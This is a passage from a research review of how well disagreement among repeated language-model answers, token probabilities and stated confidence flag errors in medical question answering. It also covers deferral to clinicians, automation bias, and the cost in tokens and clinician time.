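| GPT-4.1, 0.3 | 341 | 158 | 46 | 161 |

With GPT-4o at the stricter cut-off of 0.3, the system answers 334 questions, 79 of them wrongly, and refers the other 372 to radiologists, including 110 that the model had right. The model was wrong on 83% of the 207 questions referred at a cut-off of 0.6, but on only 55% of the 165 added by tightening it to 0.3.

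Two of the published accuracy figures appear to be misprints. The abstract gives 63.8% for GPT-4.1 at the stricter cut-off, but the model was right on 284 of the 373 questions it answered in one dataset and 57 of the 126 in the other, or 341 of 499 (68.3%). The paper's stated gain of 13.5 points over 54.8% also gives 68.3%. The same two checks give 65.9% for GPT-4o at the looser cut-off, rather than the printed 62.9%. The table uses the recalculated figures.

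At a cut-off of 0.3, 23% of GPT-4o's errors got through, compared with 50% of GPT-4.1's, because GPT-4.1's answers varied less. When the cut-offs were set so that each model answered 499 questions (0.6 for GPT-4o and 0.3 for GPT-4.1), the error counts were much closer, at 170 for GPT-4o and 158 for GPT-4.1. A hospital that upgraded its model and kept the old cut-off could let through a larger share of errors without noticing.

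Overall accuracy also depends heavily on easy questions. In one dataset, three quarters of the questions are about the type of scan, the imaging plane or the organ shown, which a radiologist would normally know already. The remaining quarter are about what is abnormal. The questions in the other dataset require a diagnosis.

| Questions | Model | Right without filter | Answered at 0.3 | Right among those answered |
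|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan type, plane or organ (375) | GPT-4o | 74% | 294 | 237 (81%) |
| Scan type, plane or organ (375) | GPT-4.1 | 80% | 342 | 281 (82%) |
| Abnormality (125) | GPT-4o | 14% | 11 | 4 (36%) |
| Abnormality (125) | GPT-4.1 | 13% | 31 | 3 (10%) |
| Diagnosis (206) | GPT-4o | 34% | 29 | 14 (48%) |
| Diagnosis (206) | GPT-4.1 | 34% | 126 | 57 (45%) |

On abnormality questions, GPT-4o answered 11 of 125 and got 7 of those wrong. GPT-4.1 answered 31 and got 28 wrong, and its accuracy was slightly lower with the filter than without it. On abnormality and diagnosis questions combined, GPT-4o answered 40 of 331 and got 22 wrong.

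About half of GPT-4o's improvement in accuracy, from 51.7% to 76.3%, comes from easy questions making up a larger share of those it answered. With the original mix of easy and hard questions, accuracy would have been about 64%. Disagreement did identify the hard questions, but a hospital could get much of the same benefit by not using the model to look for abnormalities.

A filter saves clinicians' time, but it improves overall accuracy only if the system answers its questions more accurately than the clinician would have answered the same ones. Suppose a radiologist would get 90% of the 706 questions right, or 635. If GPT-4o answers 334 of them and the radiologist answers the other 372 at the same accuracy, the number of correct answers falls to about 590.

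Wienholt and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say that a radiologist should verify outputs in safety-critical uses before anyone acts on them. If radiologists follow that advice, they still review every question, and the filter only shows which ones need the most attention. The results are also a best case, because the models saw single images, and for the diagnosis questions the researchers had hand-picked the key slices of the scans.

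### Why the answers disagree

Referring a question to a clinician makes sense when the model cannot answer it reliably, but samples can also disagree for other reasons. In a hypothetical case, a clinician asks which antibiotic to give a woman with a bladder infection, and ten samples split evenly between nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim. The entropy is the same in all three situations below.

| Situation | Cause of the disagreement | Useful response |
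|---|---|---|
| Her record shows severe kidney disease, which rules out nitrofurantoin, but half the samples recommend it | The model does not apply this fact reliably | Refer the question to a clinician |
| The question does not mention whether she is in early pregnancy, when doctors usually avoid trimethoprim | Missing information | Ask her |
| Either drug would be suitable | Several acceptable treatments | Show both, with their advantages and risks |

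In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models four questions, five times each, about decisions on which doctors differ. One was whether to send a patient home after treatment for pneumonia despite a small rise in creatinine, a marker of kidney function. Another was whether to transfuse a patient with heart failure whose haemoglobin had just fallen below the usual threshold.

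On the transfusion question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 each split three to two. A system that treated these splits as a sign of error would refer the question to a doctor who may be no more certain. It would be more useful to show the doctor the case for each option, such as the risk that a transfusion would overload the heart with fluid and the risk of leaving the anaemia untreated.

On the discharge question, by contrast, GPT-4o and OpenEvidence, a model for medical questions, recommended discharge in all five runs, while GPT-o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended keeping the patient in hospital in all five. Each of these four models had an entropy of zero, even though the question has no settled answer. Gemini based its recommendation on a misapplied definition of acute kidney injury every time. Comparing different models would have revealed this disagreement. None of the six models' answers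 mentioned that the decisions were uncertain.

Missing information does not reliably produce disagreement either. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to remove key details from medical examination questions. They also made versions of the original and shortened questions with an added option to abstain. They measured uncertainty by the length of the answer shortlist that conformal prediction produced, using token probabilities instead of repeated samples. Removing details increased uncertainty much less than adding the option to abstain did. Part of that difference may arise because an extra option allows a longer shortlist.

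Human reviewers who checked some of the shortened questions typically rated the missing details as essential, and judged that abstaining was right in 77.6% of cases. The model abstained in only 13.2% of the cases that called for it, and 71.4% of its abstentions were appropriate. These percentages fit a sample of 49 questions in which 38 called for abstention and the model abstained on seven, five of them appropriately. Abstaining on seven questions at random would have done about as well, but a sample this small cannot rule out that the model has some ability to tell when it should abstain.

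Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning had little effect on how often the models abstained. Switching on the reasoning mode of Qwen models made them abstain slightly less often.

### When to ask the patient

Asking the patient is the better response if the answer is quick to get and could change the recommendation. In the antibiotic example, a system could check whether the answer matters by drawing two more sets of samples, one with "she is in early pregnancy" added to the question and one with "she is not pregnant". If the samples agree on nitrofurantoin in the first case and still split in the second, pregnancy is worth asking about, although the answer may not settle the choice. If they split the same way in both, the question would not help. This check is untested, and it would miss any fact nobody thought to add.

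Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether models choose sensibly between diagnosing, asking and deferring. They took 50 synthetic patients and showed the models 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each patient's recorded findings, which made 200 test cases. Each test had up to four steps:

1. The model sees the findings, but the prompt does not reveal whether any are missing.
2. It gives a diagnosis, asks for more information or defers to a clinician.
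3. If it asks, it receives a list of questions about the missing findings, chooses one and gets the recorded answer.
4. It must then diagnose or defer.

Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed on the action in 137 of the 200 cases. Even with all the findings available, Qwen requested more findings in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. How many questions a system sends to patients or clinicians may therefore depend as much on the model as on the case.

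In a comparison across 105 cases, the question Qwen chose was not clearly better than one drawn at random from the same list.

| After one extra answer | Question chosen by Qwen | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 46 | 40 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 25 | 20 |
| Deferred to a clinician | 34 | 45 |

When Qwen asked its own question, it made 11 more diagnoses, but five of the extra ones were wrong. The differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the extra information led the model to diagnose more often without making its diagnoses more reliable.

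The researchers also ran Qwen on the same 200 cases with only two choices, diagnose or abstain, and found that the option to ask did not make the system safer overall.

| Outcome | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

Asking or deferring prevented 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses, but it also lost 43 of the 105 correct ones, and new errors appeared elsewhere. The share of diagnoses that were wrong rose from 23% to 28%. Some correct diagnoses were lost because the test counted a case as unresolved if Qwen asked for more information when none was left. In a clinic, a patient could answer "I've told you everything" and the system could continue.

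Yang and Wu had no record of the best action in each case, and each model chose its action once, at a temperature of 0. The study shows that a model's own choice to ask is a poor guide, but it did not test whether disagreement among repeated samples would be a better one.

Sometimes the missing information will arrive without anyone asking for it. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a small model to follow a patient's conversation with an ambulance crew or doctor and decide, as it goes on, whether to suggest a diagnosis or wait. To help produce the training data, they sampled several diagnoses from a model at successive points in each conversation and looked for the earliest point after which enough of them stayed correct. They trained the small model to wait until about that point, then refined it with rewards for correct, early and stable diagnoses.

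The first diagnosis the system suggested was right in 76.7% of 60 ambulance simulations and 51.2% of 69 medical interviews. Waiting to hear more is easy if the patient is still talking, but it delays help, and in an emergency a crew may have to act before they have learned enough from the conversation.

### Prescribing for epilepsy in Uganda

The most detailed test of deferral on real patient records comes from children's epilepsy clinics in Uganda. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked a model to predict from the clinic's notes which drugs the treating physician had prescribed. With a basic prompt, the model tended to follow Western prescribing habits that did not fit local practice. Repeated runs might well have agreed on these mistakes, so the researchers first adapted the model's instructions to the clinic.

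Their system, MANANA, learned from the records of 50 patients. It compared its predictions with the actual prescriptions, collected lessons that recurred across visits and rewrote its instructions in 15 rounds. This left a series of different prompts. For a new patient, the system runs the five prompts that did best on a separate group of patients, and each lists three possible drug combinations. The score of a combination y is

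score(y) = Σ wₖ × π(position of y in list k)

where wₖ is the weight of prompt k, based on its past accuracy, and π is 0.85 for first place, 0.11 for second and 0.04 for third. If the five prompts have equal weight, and four put carbamazepine first and one puts it second, its score is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.70. The score therefore measures disagreement between prompts instead of between repeated runs of one prompt.

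Rajesh and colleagues trained the system on some patients from Cohort A and tested it on other Cohort A patients and on Cohort B, a separately collected group. The table shows the share of visits the system would handle and how often its first choice matched the physician's prescription.

| Visits handled by the system | Cohort A | Cohort B |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | 70% match | 75% match |
| Most confident half | 90% match | 95% match |
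| Most confident quarter | 96% match | 99% match |
| Score of at least 0.85 | 56% of visits, 86% match | 56% of visits, 92% match |
| Score of at least 0.90 | 33% of visits, 94% match | 40% of visits, 96% match |

The abstract's figures of 95% and 99% are for Cohort B. If the system handled the half of visits on which it was more confident, specialists would receive the other half, where its first choice matched the prescription only 50% of the time in Cohort A and 55% in Cohort B. This separation is much sharper than disagreement achieved on most examination questions. A fixed score also gave broadly similar results in both cohorts, which is encouraging for clinics that want to set a cut-off in advance.

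The system may be confident mostly at simple visits. At second visits in Cohort B, one of its three suggestions matched the prescription 95% of the time for patients on a single drug, but 61% for those on several. If confidence follows the same pattern, specialists would mainly see patients on drug combinations, who probably need them most. This would save less specialist time than the number of visits suggests, because the remaining cases take longer.

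A match with the physician's prescription does not prove the treatment was best. The physician may have chosen a drug because it was in stock or the family could afford it. A recommendation that differs from the prescription may also be a reasonable alternative, so some of the "errors" that the score detects may be cases with several acceptable treatments. Rajesh and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the test data to illustrate the trade-off, and they state that the score is not ready for use as a deferral rule. They would require a clinician to oversee every recommendation, including those with high confidence.

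### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Deferring a wrong answer to a clinician helps only if the clinician corrects it, and seeing the model's answer can make that harder. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions greatly reduced the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

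| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If radiologists reviewed GPT-4o's 262 deferred errors with the model's answers in view, and did as well as the very experienced mammography group did with wrong suggestions, they would correct about 119. The figure is only illustrative because the tasks differ and the mammography suggestions carried no warning, whereas a flag might make reviewers more sceptical. Still, this estimate is another reason to record the clinician's own opinion before showing the model's answer.

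Strong and colleagues use a different approach, called guided deferral, in which the clinician receives the uncertain case with the model's main reason for the diagnosis, its main reason against it and a probability. In one example, a spinal scan report describes narrowing around a nerve but does not name the condition this suggests, and the model gives a probability of 60%. A system that uses repeated samples could produce similar guidance by showing one explanation from each side of a split vote. Two opposing arguments may influence a reviewer less than a single confident answer, but they take longer to read.

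Wrong answers that the system does not flag are a greater danger, because nothing prompts the clinician to doubt them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of such advice. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

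*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over all six cases, so if the second group lost nothing on the three cases without errors, it lost about 28 points on the other three. The effect on physicians who read the advice may have been larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary of the trial in NEJM Clinician.

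The trial compared flawed advice with correct advice, so it does not show how the physicians would have done without AI. Some of the difference may have arisen because correct advice helped the control group. The trial also did not flag any answers, so it cannot show whether flagging some would make physicians check the others more or less carefully.

Clinicians who know that the system withholds doubtful answers may check the rest less carefully because they assume those are safe. With GPT-4o at the stricter cut-off, 24% of the remaining answers were wrong, not far below the 30% error rate of the suggestions that misled the radiologists. Wind and colleagues found that the models they tested were almost as confident in their high-risk errors as in their correct answers. They also note that the same error rate can come from many scattered mistakes or from a few catastrophic ones that keep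 recurring. A disagreement filter is less likely to catch the recurring ones.

The number of deferred questions also matters because reviewers need time to check them. If a department asked 100 questions a day like those in the radiology study, GPT-4o at the stricter cut-off would defer about 53. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly four and a half hours. If the department lacks that time, reviewers will have to rush or the hospital will have to loosen the cut-off, and either would let more errors through.

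### The lack of trials in clinics

A brief search of medical databases, preprints and the web in December 2026 found no prospective study in which clinicians used disagreement flags while caring for patients. The search could have missed a small or recent trial, but the published studies of these flags rely on examinations, simulations and old records. Wienholt and colleagues say it is an open question whether frequent deferrals would increase clinicians' trust or make the system impractical, and whether clinicians would rely too much on the answers the system does not defer.

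Recent papers on clinical use are cautious. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review from October 2026, proposes a procedure for examining disagreement between clinicians and models, but says nobody has validated it. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a study of treatment decisions for liver, pancreatic and bile duct cancers, found that answers varied when the same query was repeated. It concludes that the treating team would have to review every recommendation, and that a hospital should stay on one model version and repeat its tests periodically.

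A hospital could first test disagreement flags without putting patients at risk. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of models that grade other models' output, recommends a "silent mode", in which the software runs on real cases but clinicians do not see the results. A silent test of the flags would show how many questions the system defers in ordinary practice and how many errors it misses, but not how clinicians respond to the flags. Measuring that would take a trial in which some clinicians see the flags and others do not, and independent experts grade the final decisions, including those based on unflagged answers.

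## What sampling costs and whether a single run would do

Flagging disagreement requires several answers to every question, including the easy ones on which all the samples agree. The hospital pays for each answer in fees or hardware, and the clinician may have to wait for them. Most of that expense would be unnecessary if a single run gave nearly as good a warning.

### Time and tokens

Han and colleagues recorded the total time and tokens, including images, that each model used on an ultrasound case.

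| Model | One run | Ten runs | Twenty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 s, 4,353 tokens | 59 s, 43,423 tokens | 118 s, 86,877 tokens |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29 s, 5,551 tokens | 288 s, 55,207 tokens | 750 s, 110,344 tokens |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 s, 8,774 tokens | 544 s, 88,621 tokens | 1,104 s, 178,114 tokens |
| GPT-5 | 71 s, 6,348 tokens | 948 s, 63,956 tokens | 1,768 s, 127,879 tokens |

These times add up all the runs, so 20 runs of GPT-5 would take 29 minutes one after another. If the software sends all the requests at once, the clinician waits only for the slowest run. The expense stays the same because every run still uses its own tokens.

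The slowest run can take far longer than the average. Five of GPT-5's 1,880 calls took more than 500 seconds. At that rate, about one case in 20 would include such a call among its 20 parallel runs, leaving the clinician waiting over eight minutes. Han and colleagues suspect that service delays caused these slow calls, so a system could probably ignore them. A tighter time limit would be riskier because, if a model reasons for longer when it is unsure, dropping slow answers could remove the ones most likely to disagree.

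Some steps can't run in parallel with the samples. ProbeGuard's search for counter-evidence, which adds nearly two minutes, can start only once the samples have agreed on an answer.

Text questions use far fewer tokens. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, five reasoned answers to a MedQA question took 3,421 to 4,452 tokens in total, fewer than GPT-5 used in a single run on an ultrasound case. The models answering the MedQA questions had no reasoning mode or had it switched off.

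Free-text answers also have to be compared for meaning. Fifteen answers make 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs, and testing entailment in both directions takes up to 210 checks. If all 15 mean the same, comparing each with the first takes only 28 checks. Thirty answers make 435 pairs, so doubling the samples roughly quadruples the maximum number of checks. A small entailment model can run them with little computation, but if a commercial model does it, as in the radiology study by Wienholt and colleagues, the hospital pays for the checks too.

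### A priced example

Providers charge more for output tokens than input tokens, so a token total alone gives a range of possible prices. The table below applies the standard rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, as of 21 November 2026, to GPT-5's token counts. GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 and $40. This assumes the newer models would use as many tokens as GPT-5 did.

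| Runs on one ultrasound case | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.01–0.06 | $0.05–0.25 |
| 10 | $0.13–0.64 | $0.51–2.56 |
| 20 | $0.26–1.28 | $1.02–5.12 |

The lower figure is the cost if every token were billed as input, and the upper figure is the cost if every token were billed as output. The true cost lies between them because the images are billed as input and the reasoning as output.

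Repeated sampling can qualify for a discount on prompts the provider has recently processed. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, as of 13 November 2026, storing a prompt for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later use with Claude Opus 5.5 costs 0.05 times the normal price. The input for ten samples would therefore cost 1.25 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.7 times as much as the input for one, instead of ten times. To get the discount, the system must send the first request slightly ahead of the others. The discount does not cover output, which can make up most of the bill for a reasoning model.

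Anthropic halves its prices for batch processing, which suits work that can wait. OpenAI's page on *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same discount, along with a faster service at double the standard price. A hospital could use the batch rate to check the day's reports overnight, but not to answer a clinician at the bedside. For their recent models, both companies charge 10% more if processing must stay in a chosen region.

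Some hospitals can't send patient data to an outside company, so they have to run models on their own hardware. The consultation study ran its models this way, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters then needs about 35 gigabytes of memory for the parameters alone, compared with 140 gigabytes at 16 bits. Once the hospital has bought the hardware, extra samples cost little more than electricity when the machine would otherwise be idle. At busy times, they reduce the number of questions it can handle. A server that can complete 600 answers an hour could handle 600 questions with one run each, or 60 with ten.

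### Ways to sample less

A system set to take ten votes can stop once one answer has six, because no other answer can overtake it. A disagreement flag needs more votes, since a vote that starts with six matching answers could end unanimous or split six to four.

The system can still stop early, once the remaining samples can't change the flag. Suppose it answers only if at least eight of ten samples agree. It can stop after eight matching answers, or as soon as no answer can reach eight, for example when the first six split three to three. Every decision is the same as with all ten samples, but a question on which every sample agrees still takes eight.

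Reducing the number of samples further carries some risk. A system might draw three samples, stop if they match and otherwise draw seven more. If the model gives its usual answer on 95% of runs, the first three match about 86% of the time, and the system needs four samples on average instead of ten. But if the model splits 60 to 40 between two answers, the first three match 28% of the time, and the system would then treat an uncertain question as settled.

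The early exit in the consultation study worked in a similar way, using an average of 4.5–7.0 calls instead of nine with hardly any change in accuracy. It used fewer calls because it skipped a discussion that added little, so the result does not show how many calls a hospital could avoid with plain repeated sampling.

### Where more samples stop helping

In the ultrasound study, voting raised Claude's accuracy from 49% with one run to 52% with five and 55% with ten, and more runs did not raise it further. The uncertainty signal needed more runs for some models. For Gemini, the correlation between agreement and correctness rose from 0.35 with five runs to about 0.5 with 15. The corresponding entropy score for GPT-5 rose only from 0.38 to 0.41. Han and colleagues conclude that about ten runs are enough for stable estimates. In the consultation study, going from three samples to five raised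 the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured the effect more systematically. They had three mid-sized downloadable reasoning models answer each question ten times, stating a confidence with each answer, and then repeatedly picked smaller sets from the ten at random. The table shows the average AUROC on 818 health questions, most of them multiple-choice.

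| Samples | Agreement | Stated confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.699 | – |
| 2 | 0.634 | 0.719 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.695 | 0.738 | 0.774 |
| 8 | 0.718 | 0.743 | 0.779 |

The combined score is the unweighted average of agreement and the mean confidence stated in the samples that gave the winning answer. With two samples, it outperformed either signal alone with eight. Two samples can only match or differ, so agreement alone leaves many questions tied, and stated confidence separates them. Going from two samples to eight took four times as many model runs and improved the combined score's performance by less than 0.02.

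Stated confidence from a single run also did slightly better than agreement among five runs. One likely reason is that a reasoning model already tries and rejects alternatives within a single run. When Del and colleagues compared high and low reasoning effort in one of the models at similar token budgets, agreement was much less informative at high effort.

### The case for reading one run closely

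When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter and no reasoning, a single run can give the exact probability of each option, which repeated sampling only estimates. If the model gives option B a probability of 80%, about 80 of 100 samples at a temperature of 1 will be B. The exact probability also distinguishes 97% from 99.99%, which ten samples usually cannot do, because an option with a probability of 97% will still be chosen in all ten about three times in four.

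*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared token probabilities with stated confidence in nine models on 2,522 US medical licensing questions. Each model gave only a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, at a temperature of 0. The probability of the letter predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.87, highest for GPT-4o. Stated confidence predicted errors much less well, with an AUROC of 0.70 for GPT-4o and close to chance for several other models. Most of those models claimed at least 90% confidence almost regardless of whether they were right.

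GPT-4o was right on 98% of the answers above the best cut-off and 66% of those below it. The published error rates imply that, out of every 100 questions, the system would answer about 72 and get one or two wrong. It would defer the other 28, of which the model had about ten wrong. One short run per question would therefore be enough to catch 87% of the errors. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same questions they tested it on, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. They did not test repeated sampling, so the study cannot show which method is better.

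This advantage depends on the model answering immediately. If it reasons first, the probability of the letter is computed after the reasoning has already reached that letter, so it may be close to 1 even when another run would have reached a different option. In free text, the probability is spread over different wordings of the same answer. Testoni and Calixto had models write long answers before choosing an option. Average token probability then had an AUROC of 0.661 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.735 for s1.1-32B, another reasoning model, while semantic entropy over ten samples had 0.837 and 0.861 on the same questions.

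Token probability should not be read as the probability of a disease either. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave two older models the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients and asked whether each patient had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure. The probability of "yes" and the models' stated percentages predicted the diagnoses no better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.51. A conventional classifier trained on the same records did better. The study tested how well these scores predicted disease, not how well they predicted errors in the models' answers, and repeated sampling might have failed too.

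Token probability may still help detect errors that the model repeats on every run. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* points out that a model can give the same wrong answer every time while assigning low probability to the words in it. *TrAC* (2026) takes a similar approach, briefly asking the model for its answer again after its reasoning to measure how well that single line of reasoning supports the answer.

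### Hesitation in the reasoning

Testoni and Calixto also looked for signs of doubt in the reasoning itself. For each run, they counted the tokens in the reasoning, the questions the model asked itself and the times it wrote "Wait". They then used 40% of the questions to fit a simple linear formula that predicts from these counts whether an answer is correct, and tested it on the rest.

The formula had an AUROC of 0.793 for DeepSeek-R1-70B, clearly better than token probabilities, and 0.769 for s1.1-32B, no better than the probability of the whole answer (0.773). The formula's calibration error was lower than that of semantic entropy (0.014 against 0.051 for DeepSeek), but this comparison favours the formula because the researchers had fitted it, and not semantic entropy, to right and wrong answers.

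A hospital would need past cases with known answers to fit its own formula, and probably new ones whenever it changed models. It would also need to see the model's reasoning, which some commercial services hide or summarise. Counting "Wait" may work only for models that have learned to write it when they reconsider.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking a model to state its confidence requires no access to its probabilities or reasoning, and it works with any form of answer. Newer models also seem to rate their confidence more accurately. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. They then showed each model its own answers and asked it to rate its certainty in each from 0 to 100. The average calibration error was 0.060 for Claude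 Sonnet 4.5 and 0.063 for GPT-5, compared with 0.127 for GPT-4o.

These figures do not measure how well the models' scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, because a well-calibrated score can still rank answers poorly. Calibration also varied by specialty, with an average calibration error of 0.041 in dermatology and 0.141 in social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

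The ultrasound study measured how well stated confidence could pick out errors. Confidence from the first run had an AUROC of 0.719 for GPT-5 and 0.706 for Claude, but only 0.532 for Gemini, the most accurate of the four models. Han and colleagues suspect that the GPT-5 and Claude results were partly luck, because averaging confidence over 20 runs lowered both AUROCs.

### Predicting disagreement from a single run

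Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2024, were an early attempt to get the disagreement signal without repeated sampling for each new question. The researchers first compute semantic entropy on a set of training questions by sampling repeatedly. They then train a simple classifier to predict whether the entropy is high from the model's internal state during one run. After that, each new question needs only one run. Training requires no answer key, because the classifier learns to predict disagreement rather than correctness.

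But even a probe that predicts disagreement perfectly would miss the errors that disagreement misses. The classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on right and wrong answers doesn't share this limit. Both methods suit a hospital that runs its own model better than one that rents a commercial model.

| Signal | What it needs | Use on free text |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities from the provider, which Claude and Gemini did not offer when the 2024 tests began | Weak, because wording affects the score |
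| Reasoning features | Visible reasoning and past cases with known answers | Promising, but tested only where the answer was one of the listed options |
| Stated confidence | Nothing beyond the answer | Possible, but reliability varies by model |
| Semantic entropy probe | The model's internal state and a set of training questions | Possible, because the method compares meanings during training |
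| Repeated sampling | Several runs | Possible, if software groups the answers by meaning |

### One run against many on the same questions

Several studies allow a comparison with the task and model held fixed. The table shows AUROCs for a single run and for repeated sampling.

| Questions and model | Single run | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 (stated confidence) | 0.790 (agreement, 20 runs) |
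| Ultrasound, GPT-5 | 0.719 (stated confidence) | 0.740 (agreement, 20 runs) |
| Ultrasound, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.706 (stated confidence) | 0.668 (agreement, 20 runs) |
| Ultrasound, GPT-4o | 0.597 (stated confidence) | 0.577 (agreement, 20 runs) |
| Health questions, three models | 0.699 (stated confidence) | 0.718 (agreement, 8 runs) |
| Clinical examinations, DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.793 (reasoning features) | 0.837 (semantic entropy, 10 runs) |
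| Clinical examinations, s1.1-32B | 0.769 (reasoning features) | 0.861 (semantic entropy, 10 runs) |

Repeated sampling is ahead in five of the seven rows, but by a wide margin only for Gemini and s1.1-32B. The comparisons are not perfectly even. In the ultrasound study, the single-run score applies to the first answer, while agreement applies to the majority answer. That study also has only 94 cases, so most of the differences could be due to chance. In the clinical examinations, shuffling the options between samples may have given semantic entropy an advantage.

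None of these rows involves fully open answers. According to Testoni and Calixto, the 2024 study of open-ended diagnosis and treatment found that agreement among samples separated right from wrong answers better than the single-run methods it tested. This open-ended setting is the closest to a clinician's question, though the models in the study are now old.

A medical system could run the model once, accept answers that pass a confidence check, and sample further only on the rest. *The First Token Knows* (2026), a study of factual questions outside medicine, recommends the entropy of the first answer token as an initial check that takes little compute, with a separate cut-off for each field. This check would miss wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence, but repeated sampling would miss many of those too.

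### Cheaper models and the cost of a clinician's time

The price of extra samples is falling. On 27 September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, then its most expensive general model. Eight weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less, and the price of re-reading a stored prompt had fallen from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens. For the cheaper Sol models, that price fell from $0.20 to $0.10, while standard input and output prices stayed the same.

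Using a cheaper model lowers the cost of sampling but not the cost of clinician review. If a review takes five minutes and the reviewer's time costs $120 an hour, each review costs $10. For 100 ultrasound cases, going from one run to ten would add at most $58 with GPT-6.2 Sol, so the extra runs would pay for themselves if the better signal avoided six unnecessary reviews. With GPT-6.2 Astra, they would add up to $230 and would have to avoid 23 reviews. Deferring 53 of the 100 cases would cost $530 in reviews with either model.

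At these prices, saving a few model calls matters less than sending the right questions to clinicians, at least with the cheaper model. But the money for four runs of GPT-6.2 Sol would also pay for one run of GPT-6.2 Astra of the same length, and the stronger model might avoid errors that Sol would repeat in all four. A hospital could test both options on its own past cases, counting the errors that reach a clinician unflagged and the reviews each option creates.
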